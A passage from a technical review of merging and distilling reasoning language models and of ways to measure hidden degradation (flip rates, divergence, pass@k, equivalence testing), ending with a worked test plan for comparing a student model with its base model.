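on most of the medical examples, with λ = 0.3 by default. Suppose a weight has a benefit of 0.05. A harm of 0.10 counts as 0.03, so the method should accept the change. A harm of 0.20 counts as 0.06, so it should reject it.

The rule as printed in the paper does not do this. It gives the harm a negative sign, adds it to the domain score and accepts changes whose total is negative, so more harm makes acceptance more likely. This is probably a sign error in the text, and the published code would show which version the researchers ran. In a Llama merge, removing the harm term lowered the average over four tests from 68.3% to 41.4%.

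### How ReasonAny chooses weights

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) seems to use the opposite criterion. It selects the reasoning model's weights with the smallest gradients on reasoning examples and the specialist's weights with the largest gradients on examples from its field. Each set contains 5% of the weights by default. It discards any weight that appears in both sets, so neither model can overwrite the other. It then adds the selected changes to the base model, leaving at least 90% of the base model's weights unchanged.

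The choice is based on an experiment where the researchers added only part of the reasoning model's weight change to Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored up to 83.2% on GSM8K when they added the changes with the smallest gradients, but collapsed when they added those with the largest. The paper concludes that reasoning ability lies mainly in weights with small gradients.

A simpler explanation is that these changes did little to the model. Lee and colleagues measured 82.8% on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, so a score of 83.2% may just mean that the base model still worked. The experiment shows which changes are safe to add, but showing that the changes carry reasoning ability would require a test that the base model fails, such as AIME.

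The two methods are less contradictory than they look because they start from different models. RCP-Merging starts with all the reasoning model's weight changes and has to avoid damaging them, while ReasonAny starts with the base model and has to find changes that work without the rest. A weight with a large gradient may be essential in the complete reasoning model but harmful when copied on its own.

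ReasonAny's merge of the reasoning model with a safety-tuned model scored 86.3% on GSM8K, compared with the reasoning model's 87.2%. The paper describes this as recovering 98.91% of reasoning capability. On harder tests, the merged model lost much more:

| Test | Safety-tuned model | Reasoning model | ReasonAny merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.4% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| MATH-500 | 74.0% | 86.2% | 69.4% |
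| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| HumanEval | 50.6% | 76.6% | 64.7% |

On MATH-500, the merge scored 69.4%, lower than both models it came from. This result may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same score for its safety and medical merges, which are different models. Many of the scores for competing methods are also identical across the two sets of results. At least some of these repeated scores are probably copying errors.

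*ReasonAny* also points out that a broken model can look safe. A merge made with DARE answered 0.5% of GSM8K questions correctly but had a harm score of zero on the safety test HarmBench, because the classifier did not flag its incoherent output as harmful. Merged models that look equally safe on fixed tests can also differ under harder ones.

### A mismatched base model

Part of the collapse in both studies may come from the choice of base model. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-weight student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but both papers use the general Qwen2.5-7B as the base. The "reasoning" weight change therefore also includes all the changes Qwen's developers made to produce the mathematics model. A larger change is more likely to break a merge, as the previous section explained.

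Perplexity figures in *ReasonAny* fit this explanation. At 7 billion weights, merging with the safety-tuned model gave a perplexity of 2,420 with TIES and over 500,000 with DARE. At 14 billion, where DeepSeek started from the general Qwen model, the same methods gave 6.8 and 6.3, close to the safety-tuned model's own 6.6. The larger models might also be easier to merge for other reasons. In *RCP-Merging*, ordinary merges of Llama models also lost accuracy, even though DeepSeek trained its Llama student from the general Llama model, so a mismatched base can't be the only cause.

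The 7-billion-parameter student's weight change can be measured from either the general model or the mathematics model. Merging each specialist with each version of that change would show how much of the failure comes from the mismatch.

### Abilities that accuracy does not cover

These studies mostly measure accuracy, response length, perplexity and whether the output is readable. Wu and colleagues, *RCP-Merging* and *ReasonAny* do not report pass@k or calibration, and none inserts an error into a trace to see whether the merged model recovers. Their test problems come from established benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. Few studies seem to test these abilities directly in merged reasoning models.

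*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures pass@k and average accuracy for linear blends of an instruction-tuned model and a long-trace model. It describes three stages with distinct reasoning behaviour as the long-trace model's share grows, and reports that a well-chosen linear blend beats more complicated merging methods. A linear blend is therefore an important comparison for layer-wise methods, provided that the developer does not choose the blend's proportions on the test problems.

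### Averaging checkpoints to recover variety

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that merging can repair a hidden loss. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data, and sampled 100 attempts per test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell, so a developer who watched only pass@1 would have missed the decline.

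The model was concentrating on one answer to each problem, and increasingly on one way of reaching it. Even when that makes a model right more often on average, it can leave some problems with almost no chance of a correct attempt. Dang and colleagues express this with a limit,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2)

for k of at least 2, where e is the average error rate and v is the variance of pass@1 across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has no variance and a pass@2 of 1 − 0.25 = 75%. The second has a variance of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 1 − 0.5 = 50%, so a second attempt never helps it.

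The repair was to average the weights of the last checkpoint and an early one, saved after the first training pass, in equal parts. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. With Gemma on MATH-500, it also did 5 to 7% better when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among many attempts. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also increased variety but lowered pass@1.

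The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either the early or the last checkpoint. A simplified mathematical model in the paper suggests why variety matters at this stage. When several strategies are equally good, standard algorithms eventually settle on one. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the strategies in their original proportions but does not add variety.

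Zhou and Li also blended checkpoints to recover lost solutions. The idea comes from image classification, where *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to keep it accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. It recommends equal shares of the two when the developer has no better information, because the best fixed share improved average accuracy by at most 0.4 points over an equal split.

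Averaging checkpoints is easier than the merges described above because both models come from one training run and have similar weights. Most of Dang and colleagues' models were also small, and each was tested on the kind of problem it had trained on. The exception is a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and tested on AIME 2024. Its pass@k did not fall, but grew more slowly while pass@1 kept rising. Averaging the final checkpoint with one from the third of five training epochs improved both measures. Averaging can therefore help distilled students, but the loss it repaired here was milder.

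### Calibration and several teachers

Merging can also help when a model's confidence has grown faster than its accuracy. Researchers reported in 2025 that merging a fine-tuned model with its base model improved calibration. Dang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that suggests one reason. Once it classifies every training example correctly, further training mainly enlarges its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. For example, if the score for one option is 1 early in training and 4 at the end, its probability rises from 73% to 98%. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the early and final weights also averages the scores, giving 2.5 and a probability of 92%. This improves calibration only if the final model was overconfident. Language models are not linear, so this is only a possible explanation for the reported improvement.

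Merge-of-Thought distillation averages weights during distillation. It trains a copy of the student on each teacher's traces and averages the copies' weights, instead of training one student on a mixture of all the teachers' traces. Averaging favours what the teachers have in common. With three teachers, a weight change of 0.03 that appears in every copy stays at 0.03, while a change of the same size that appears in only one copy shrinks to 0.01.

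Averaging copies of a student trained on different teachers might protect it from weaknesses that come from a single teacher, such as the poor recovery from distractions that Li and Goyal saw in students of AM-Thinking-32B. It might also weaken a useful method that only one teacher had. Benchmark accuracy would not distinguish these effects. Researchers could distinguish them by giving the averaged student and the separate copies the same distraction test and counting the distinct solutions each produces.

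## How hidden degradation is measured

Benchmark accuracy does not change when gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a base model and its student each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the student misses 60 that the base model got right and gets right 60 that the base model missed. Both models score 80%, although they differ in correctness on 120 questions, or 12% of the benchmark.

Flips are common even when two models have the same score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals using public records of individual answers. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, and the median flip rate among those 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had gotten right, and 34 right that the original had gotten wrong.

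### Flips between two runs of one model

A model also flips against itself, because a program draws its tokens at random. If a model solves a question with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that two runs of the same model disagree on a question is zero if the model always or never solves it, and ½ if it solves it half the time. Suppose the base model always solves 700 of the 1,000 questions, never solves 100 and solves the other 200 half the time. Its accuracy averages 80%, and two runs disagree on about 100 questions. If the student had the same probabilities, about 100 of the 120 flips would have appeared without any training.

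Researchers therefore need to know this noise rate before they can interpret a flip rate. If the base model solves a question with probability p and the student with probability q, then

flip rate between the models − average of their own noise rates = (p − q)²

averaged over all questions. With a flip rate of 12% and noise rates of 10%, the excess is 0.02, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 points in the chance of solving a question. A question that goes from always solved to never solved adds 1 to the sum, while one that falls from 60% to 50% adds only 0.01. Flips are therefore better at revealing a few large changes than many small ones.

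Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness of sampling but not all the noise. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) found that the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of steps, because the computer stored the scores at low precision. A tiny difference in arithmetic can decide such a tie, and all the later text depends on which token is chosen. To account for this, Blagojevich and Sunderland, whose work is described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), count only the flips beyond those that occur when they change the software, restart it or change the number of inputs processed together.

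The wording of a question also affects a model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared a model's original answers with its most common answers to reworded questions. Up to 23.12% of the answers differed even where accuracy did not, so a fair comparison of two models has to use identical wording for both.

Scoring can introduce a larger error than any of these. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's output, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

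### How many questions a claim of equality needs

Failing to find a difference in accuracy does not show that two models are equal, because a small test would miss most differences. To support a claim of equality, a developer can choose the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and test whether the true difference is smaller. Singh gives the number of questions needed as

questions = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate ÷ margin²

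The constant 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the models equal at or below 5%. Singh uses 0.842 to give truly equal models an 80% chance of passing, but they pass only about 60% of the time, because the measured difference can be too far from zero in either direction. An 80% chance requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282. With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives 1,855 questions and the corrected formula gives about 2,570. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many.

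With 1,000 questions and the same flip rate, two models would pass only if their measured accuracies differed by less than about 0.2 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the standard error alone would be about 6 points. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

### Flips and divergence in compressed models

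In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They mainly studied quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, but also pruning, which removes weights or whole layers. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution, 12% to 30% flipped.

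Gains balance losses even though a wrong multiple-choice answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the models being less sure of their wrong answers. When an answer was wrong, the model's top two choices usually had closer probabilities, so a small disturbance could more easily swap them. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

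Suppose such a model initially answers 60% of questions correctly. It then switches from right to wrong on 3% of all questions and changes its wrong answer on another 5.3%. If half of those changed answers are correct, it gains 2.6%, which nearly cancels the loss.

The same Llama model also wrote worse responses, although its MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original's. GPT-4 graded its replies in 80 short conversations, and the average score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not matter for a given use.

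Dutta and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each compressed model and its original. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the flip rate was 0.98. Almeida Felicio asked what such a number means for a model's choices, and compared KL with another measure,

total variation = ½ Σ |q(a) − π(a)|

where q and π are the original and compressed models' probabilities for token a after the same text. The study averages this over all positions in the text.

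Suppose the original model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.3, while the compressed model gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The total variation is 0.1, and "so" is still the first choice. "But" could overtake "so" only if the total variation were at least 0.15, half the original gap, because the loss for "so" and the gain for "but" must add up to at least 0.3.

Almeida Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. On programming text that the main study had not used, the ratio stayed close to 1 for eight of the models but fell to 0.91 for one new model.

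KL is harder to convert into changed choices because it grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability. In the example above, KL is 0.023, and halving the shift would reduce it to about 0.006. Squaring also gives large shifts extra weight. A single shift of 0.2 has the same sum of squares as a shift of 0.02 at each of 100 tokens, but the 100 smaller shifts move ten times as much probability in total.

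KL can therefore mislead readers who compare reports that use different models or texts. Among pairs of altered models whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL put the wrong model closer to its original in 10.8% of cases, and ranking by total variation did so in 1.3%. When both models had the same original and were tested on the same text, the KL ranking was wrong in 0.2% of cases.

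Neither KL divergence nor the rate of changed token choices shows whether a change does harm. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that produced the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed choices, but one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### What carries over to distillation and merging

The studies by Dutta and colleagues and by Almeida Felicio concern compression, chiefly quantization and pruning, but counting flips works for any two models. The rule that a first choice can change only if total variation reaches half the gap between the top two probabilities applies to any two models that share a vocabulary.

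The ratio near 1 may not hold for distilled or merged models. It arises because compression disturbs a model's token scores much as random noise would, whereas distillation pushes them consistently towards a teacher's scores. Almeida Felicio lists distillation and fine-tuning as untested, and the study's nine kinds of change did not include merging. The explanation for balanced gains and losses also assumes that disturbances are small and have no consistent direction, so a distilled or merged model may lose many more correct answers than it gains.

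A compressed model is supposed to behave like its original, so every flip is a failure to copy it. But developers train a student to improve on its base model, so many flips from wrong to right are intended. Evaluations of student or merged models therefore need to count flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right.

### Questions lost and gained after training

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) made such counts for nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They ran about 100 question sets at least three times each, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response.

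The researchers corrected the multiple-choice results for guessing. With k options, a model that guesses is wrong k − 1 times for every lucky success. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it got right by luck is therefore (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). They then estimate

losses due to guessing = lucky share before training × error rate after training

and subtract this from the measured losses, with a similar correction for gains. In the opening example, if every question has four options, the lucky share is 6.7% and the correction is 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3%. The loss of 6% becomes 4.7%. (The paper's own example gives a corrected loss of about 6% where its formula gives 8%.)

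This correction is probably too small because it applies the error rate for all questions, while lucky guesses occur only on questions the model does not know. If the model still has to guess on them after training, it will be wrong three-quarters of the time. Guessing alone would then turn 5% of all answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, which is most of the 12% in the example. Harmon and colleagues saw the same overall trends when they counted only outcomes that were the same in two runs, which removes many lucky guesses.

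The table gives the corrected shares of questions that three DeepSeek students lost and gained relative to their base models. The competition problems needed no correction because they have no answer options.

| Questions | Qwen, 7B: lost / gained | Qwen, 32B: lost / gained | Llama, 8B: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.8% / 50.5% | 1.3% / 50.3% | 0.6% / 49.2% |
| Science and technology | 4.6% / 18.5% | 2.4% / 13.3% | 6.4% / 19.3% |
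| General knowledge | 20.1% / 9.3% | 15.3% / 6.8% | 11.7% / 10.8% |
| Sport and films | 19.3% / 5.6% | 18.8% / 2.5% | 29.0% / 2.8% |
| All groups | 8.7% / 14.3% | 6.0% / 10.0% | 9.3% / 15.4% |

Each student gained more than it lost overall, so its average would have hidden the losses in general knowledge and on questions about sport and films. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size lost 25.3% of the sport and film questions, nearly as many as the distilled one, so reasoning traces may not be the cause.

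A model can fail a test question even though it still has the relevant knowledge. In a comparison with base models, models specialized for coding appeared to have lost a great deal of knowledge when the prompt contained no worked examples. Some of them had put the right answer inside a program, where the scoring rule could not find it. Adding examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent loss.

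Merging did not reliably recover lost questions. Harmon and colleagues blended three 7-billion-weight models with the models they came from. Their results followed the size of the weight change, measured as the length of the task vector divided by the length of the original weights:

- OpenThinker had changed by 1.8%, and one of its blends was slightly better overall than either source.
- OpenThinker3 had changed by just over 20%, and its blends often repeated words without reaching an answer.
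- Qwen2.5-Coder had changed by 87%, and its blends lost questions in every subject.

Three models are few, but the pattern agrees with the finding by Lee and colleagues that large weight changes predict failed merges.

One coding blend shows how accuracy can hide the effects of a merge. Its accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 54.8%, compared with 54.0% for the coding model, yet 9.5% of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 10.0% from wrong to right. The starting scores match those of the instruction-tuned coding model, not the version the paper names. It is therefore uncertain which model the blend was compared with, but the losses and gains nearly cancel either way.

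### Comparison of the measurements

Flips and divergence measure only part of what a student or merged model can lose. The table compares them with the other tests for hidden degradation, roughly in order of the resources they require.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Places where token probabilities differ | Whether a difference is harmful | One pass of each model over the same text | Choice of text, and averaging over tokens |
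| Flips | Lost and gained questions that cancel out | False steps, and skills outside the benchmark | At least two runs of each model | Random sampling and guessing |
| Pass@k | Problems that no attempt now solves | Lost methods, if another method still works | k attempts per problem | Lucky guesses |
| Unseen problems | Failures on kinds of problem the benchmark lacks | Kinds of problem nobody included | New problems with checked answers | Unequal difficulty, or problems already in the training data |
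| Inserted errors | Poor recovery from a mistake | Mistakes unlike the inserted ones | Writing the errors and sampling continuations | Inserted text that is unnatural for one of the models |
| Step audit | False steps behind right answers | Whether a step influenced the answer | A judge for every step, with expert checks | Mistakes by the judge |
| Brief retraining | Whether a lost ability returns, and how well the model learns new tasks | What caused the loss | Several training runs, each with a control | Retraining that teaches the ability again |
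| Internal comparison | Missing components, or reliance on very few | Whether the difference matters in use | Access to the weights, and specialist work | Components that look alike but work differently |

### A test plan for a student that matches its base model

Suppose a developer's student and base models both score 80% on a 1,000-question benchmark. The developer should first fix the wording, the scoring rule and a token limit that neither model often reaches. It also helps to write down what will count as a loss (in this example, a margin of 2 points), since one of many tests may show a difference by chance.

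The easiest step is to measure divergence on existing texts. No divergence value shows degradation by itself, because training was meant to change the student's probabilities. Unusually large divergence on one kind of text can suggest what to test later.

The developer then runs both models 16 times on the benchmark, which gives the noise rates, the flips and pass@16. Flips count as degradation if losses exceed gains on a group of questions chosen in advance, such as the 200 hardest. For one run of each model, a rough check is

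(lost − gained) ÷ √(lost + gained)

where a result above 2 is unlikely to be chance. With 30 questions lost and 10 gained, it is 3.2. The developer must not choose the group from the same run of the base model. Questions that the base model happened to get right in one run would show losses even if it simply ran again.

A drop in pass@16 also counts as degradation if it is more than 2 points and larger than chance would explain, even if pass@1 is unchanged. For example, if a student solves the same 800 questions on every attempt, and no others, its pass@1 is 80%, the same as that of the base model described earlier, but its pass@16 is also 80%, down from the base model's 90% or so.

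The models should next be tested on new problems that require written solutions, including harder problems and kinds that the benchmark lacks. Showing that the models are equal on one kind takes about 2,600 problems of that kind if the flip rate is near 12%. Suppose that, out of 2,600 problems, the student fails 260 that the teacher solves and solves 156 that the teacher fails. The student's accuracy is then 4 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2.7 to 5.3 points. The whole interval is beyond the margin, so this counts as degradation. An interval from 0.5 to 3 points would include the margin, so the result would be inconclusive and more problems would be needed.

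To test recovery, the developer selects 200 problems that both models solve in all eight attempts. Each model then continues from two versions of the same partial solution, one containing a false step and the other a correct step of the same length. Suppose both models nearly always succeed after the correct step, but after the false step the base model solves 180 problems and the student solves 150. If only the student fails 35 of the problems and only the base model fails 5, the check above gives 4.7, and the student has become worse at recovering from errors.

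A step audit should use questions that both models answered correctly, and judges who do not know which model wrote each step. The student is degraded if it writes more false steps per trace, and if the increase remains when every uncertain step in its traces is counted as correct. The share of steps that are false is not enough to show this, since part of its rise in the medical audit came from the student writing fewer correct steps. An expert should also check a random sample from each model.

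If any of these tests finds a loss, brief retraining can help show whether the student still has the ability. The developer fine-tunes the student on the base model's answers to unrelated requests, and does the same to a copy of the base model as a control. If the student recovers the ability, that suggests distillation had suppressed it. If not, the ability may be gone or the retraining may have been too short. The original student counts as degraded in both cases.

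Retraining can also reveal a loss that did not show up in earlier tests. The developer trains the student and the base model on the same new task, several times each, and compares the results. If the student consistently ends up more than 2 points below the base model, the student has become harder to train for that task.

The last step is to compare the internals of the student and the base model. A changed circuit doesn't count as degradation by itself. If disabling one attention head harms the student much more than the base model, the developer can look for ordinary inputs that disturb that head. The student is degraded if it fails on those inputs and the base model does not.
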